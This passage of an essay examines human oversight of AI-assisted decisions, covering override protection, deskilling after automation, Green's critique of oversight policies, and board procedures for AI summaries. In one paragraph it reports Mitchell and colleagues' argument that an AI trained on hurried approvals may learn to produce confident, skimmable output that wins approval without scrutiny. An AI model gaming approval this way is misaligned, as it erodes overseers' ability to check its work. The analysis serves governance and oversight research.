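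Reviewers also need protection when they override the AI, which naviHealth's case managers lacked. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and separating the reviewer's role from that of anyone who benefits when the AI's output is accepted. These proposals are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them.

Protecting people who override the AI also has a drawback, because some overrides are bad, as Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in hiring. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, so at least one group wasn't using the best policy. A bank should therefore protect an officer who can explain an honest override that turns out badly, but still check whether her overrides are usually right.

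### How oversight decays

A review arrangement that works at first may fail several years later. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. The people who monitor a new system have usually done the job by hand. Their successors may never have done so, yet they are left with the difficult cases.

At the electrician's bank, a loan officer with 20 years' experience can recognise a builder's or electrician's uneven income. An officer who joined after the bank bought the model has mostly read files that already showed its score. If the catch rate falls from 40% to 30% as the older officers retire, reviewers of the original 1,000 decisions will remove 15 errors and add 19.

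Experience seems to partly protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions supposedly from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 45.5% for very experienced ones. When the suggestion was right, both groups rated about 80% correctly. If automation prevents junior staff from gaining that experience, the bank is slowly losing expertise it can't easily replace.

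Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that if developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of good work and train the system on it, the system may come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval without scrutiny. People would then scrutinise its work even less. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives the user something to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep up.

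A company can easily mistake worsening review for improvement. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or have stopped looking as hard. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for falling rates of disagreement, but a company can't interpret a fall without also testing how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch.

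The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. Each loan officer could assess one day's files a month with the AI's score hidden. This would take about 5% of her working time, and the bank could use her assessments as second reviews. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough.

### Proving that oversight works

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. He thinks such policies are worse than useless, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame to the employee who uses it. Companies that adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff face the same problem when they ask those staff to check its predictions.

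He would require an organisation to show, before using an algorithm with human oversight, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Developers would run experiments first with members of the public, to find problems cheaply, and then with the professionals who will do the job. The organisation would keep monitoring overrides after introducing the system. It would also publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body.

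Green wrote this for government agencies but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. Companies could easily adopt the testing, but not the public approval. A bank, for example, has no city council to give it, though its board and regulator could examine the results. Green's demand for proof is similar to Walter's, and it would force companies to test practices that now rest on intuition. His examples of such practices include requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override.

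One objection is that a company might respond by removing the reviewer, and for some decisions that would be right. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer in the example more than doubles the number of mistakes, so the company would do better to let the AI decide, audit a random sample and spend the savings on appeals. Green partly agrees. He would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mainly or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. When the algorithm is untrustworthy and discretion matters, he would have people decide without it. In mixed cases, he would have people decide by default and use the algorithm only if tests show that it helps them.

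The electrician's bank could automate routine applications, where the law allows it, and send applications from people with interrupted incomes to an employee who has time to phone them. It shouldn't rely on complaints to reveal the remaining errors, because most people don't complain, and Cigna expected that most of its patients wouldn't. An auditor has to choose which files to check, and somebody has to be able to change the model when the auditor finds a pattern of errors. The managers who approved the system are then responsible for it, as Green wants.

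### Procedures for a board

Directors can use several of these remedies, although most of the evidence comes from studies of doctors and online volunteers. The first step is an agreed policy of the kind Justice Lee found missing in the Star case. It should say which tools directors may use, for what, and who checks the results. Two academics at Monash University, Kourabas and Tsang, go further in an article for ECGI. They want boards to have access to expertise in AI and in the subject of the decision. They also want companies to disclose their use of AI and have outsiders audit it, though they admit that companies are reluctant to let auditors see their algorithms.

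The policy should also require the source papers to accompany any AI summary, with a page reference for every important figure. Directors who doubt the €400 million valuation can then find the chapter it comes from. Directors may still read only the summary, so the chair could assign two of them to read each major paper in full. With seven directors and a 600-page pack, each would read about 170 pages. Assigning more readers to each paper would add less protection than the first two provide.

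Before the discussion, each director could send the chair a short note with her view of the price, her main doubt and any relevant fact the others may not know. Ideally, the directors who read the full paper would write theirs before seeing the AI summary. Deciding first makes it harder for a confident chair or chatbot to set everyone's starting point. But people can become attached to what they have written. The veterinary radiologists who decided first later changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. A board that wants its members to persuade each other should therefore ask for doubts and facts as well as a provisional vote. The notes may also become evidence in a lawsuit, so directors need legal advice on how to keep them.

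Finally, approval should lapse when a system's role changes. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, notes that a tool can keep its approval and documentation while people start using it for something else. A model adopted to summarise documents may end up ranking them, or a supplier's update may change how it behaves. She recommends asking periodically what the system now does, who relies on it and which decisions it influences. Important updates and new connections to other software may also be reasons to reopen approval.

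Directors can't hold a new vote for every software update, so they need a threshold for which updates require one. Management could approve a change that speeds up the summaries. But if the tool that shortens complaints starts choosing which ones the board will see, the board should decide again whether to use it. The company secretary could also keep a few old papers whose most important facts the board already knows, and run them through the tool after each update. If the new version leaves out the 3% loss case on page 140, the directors will find out before they use that version for another acquisition.
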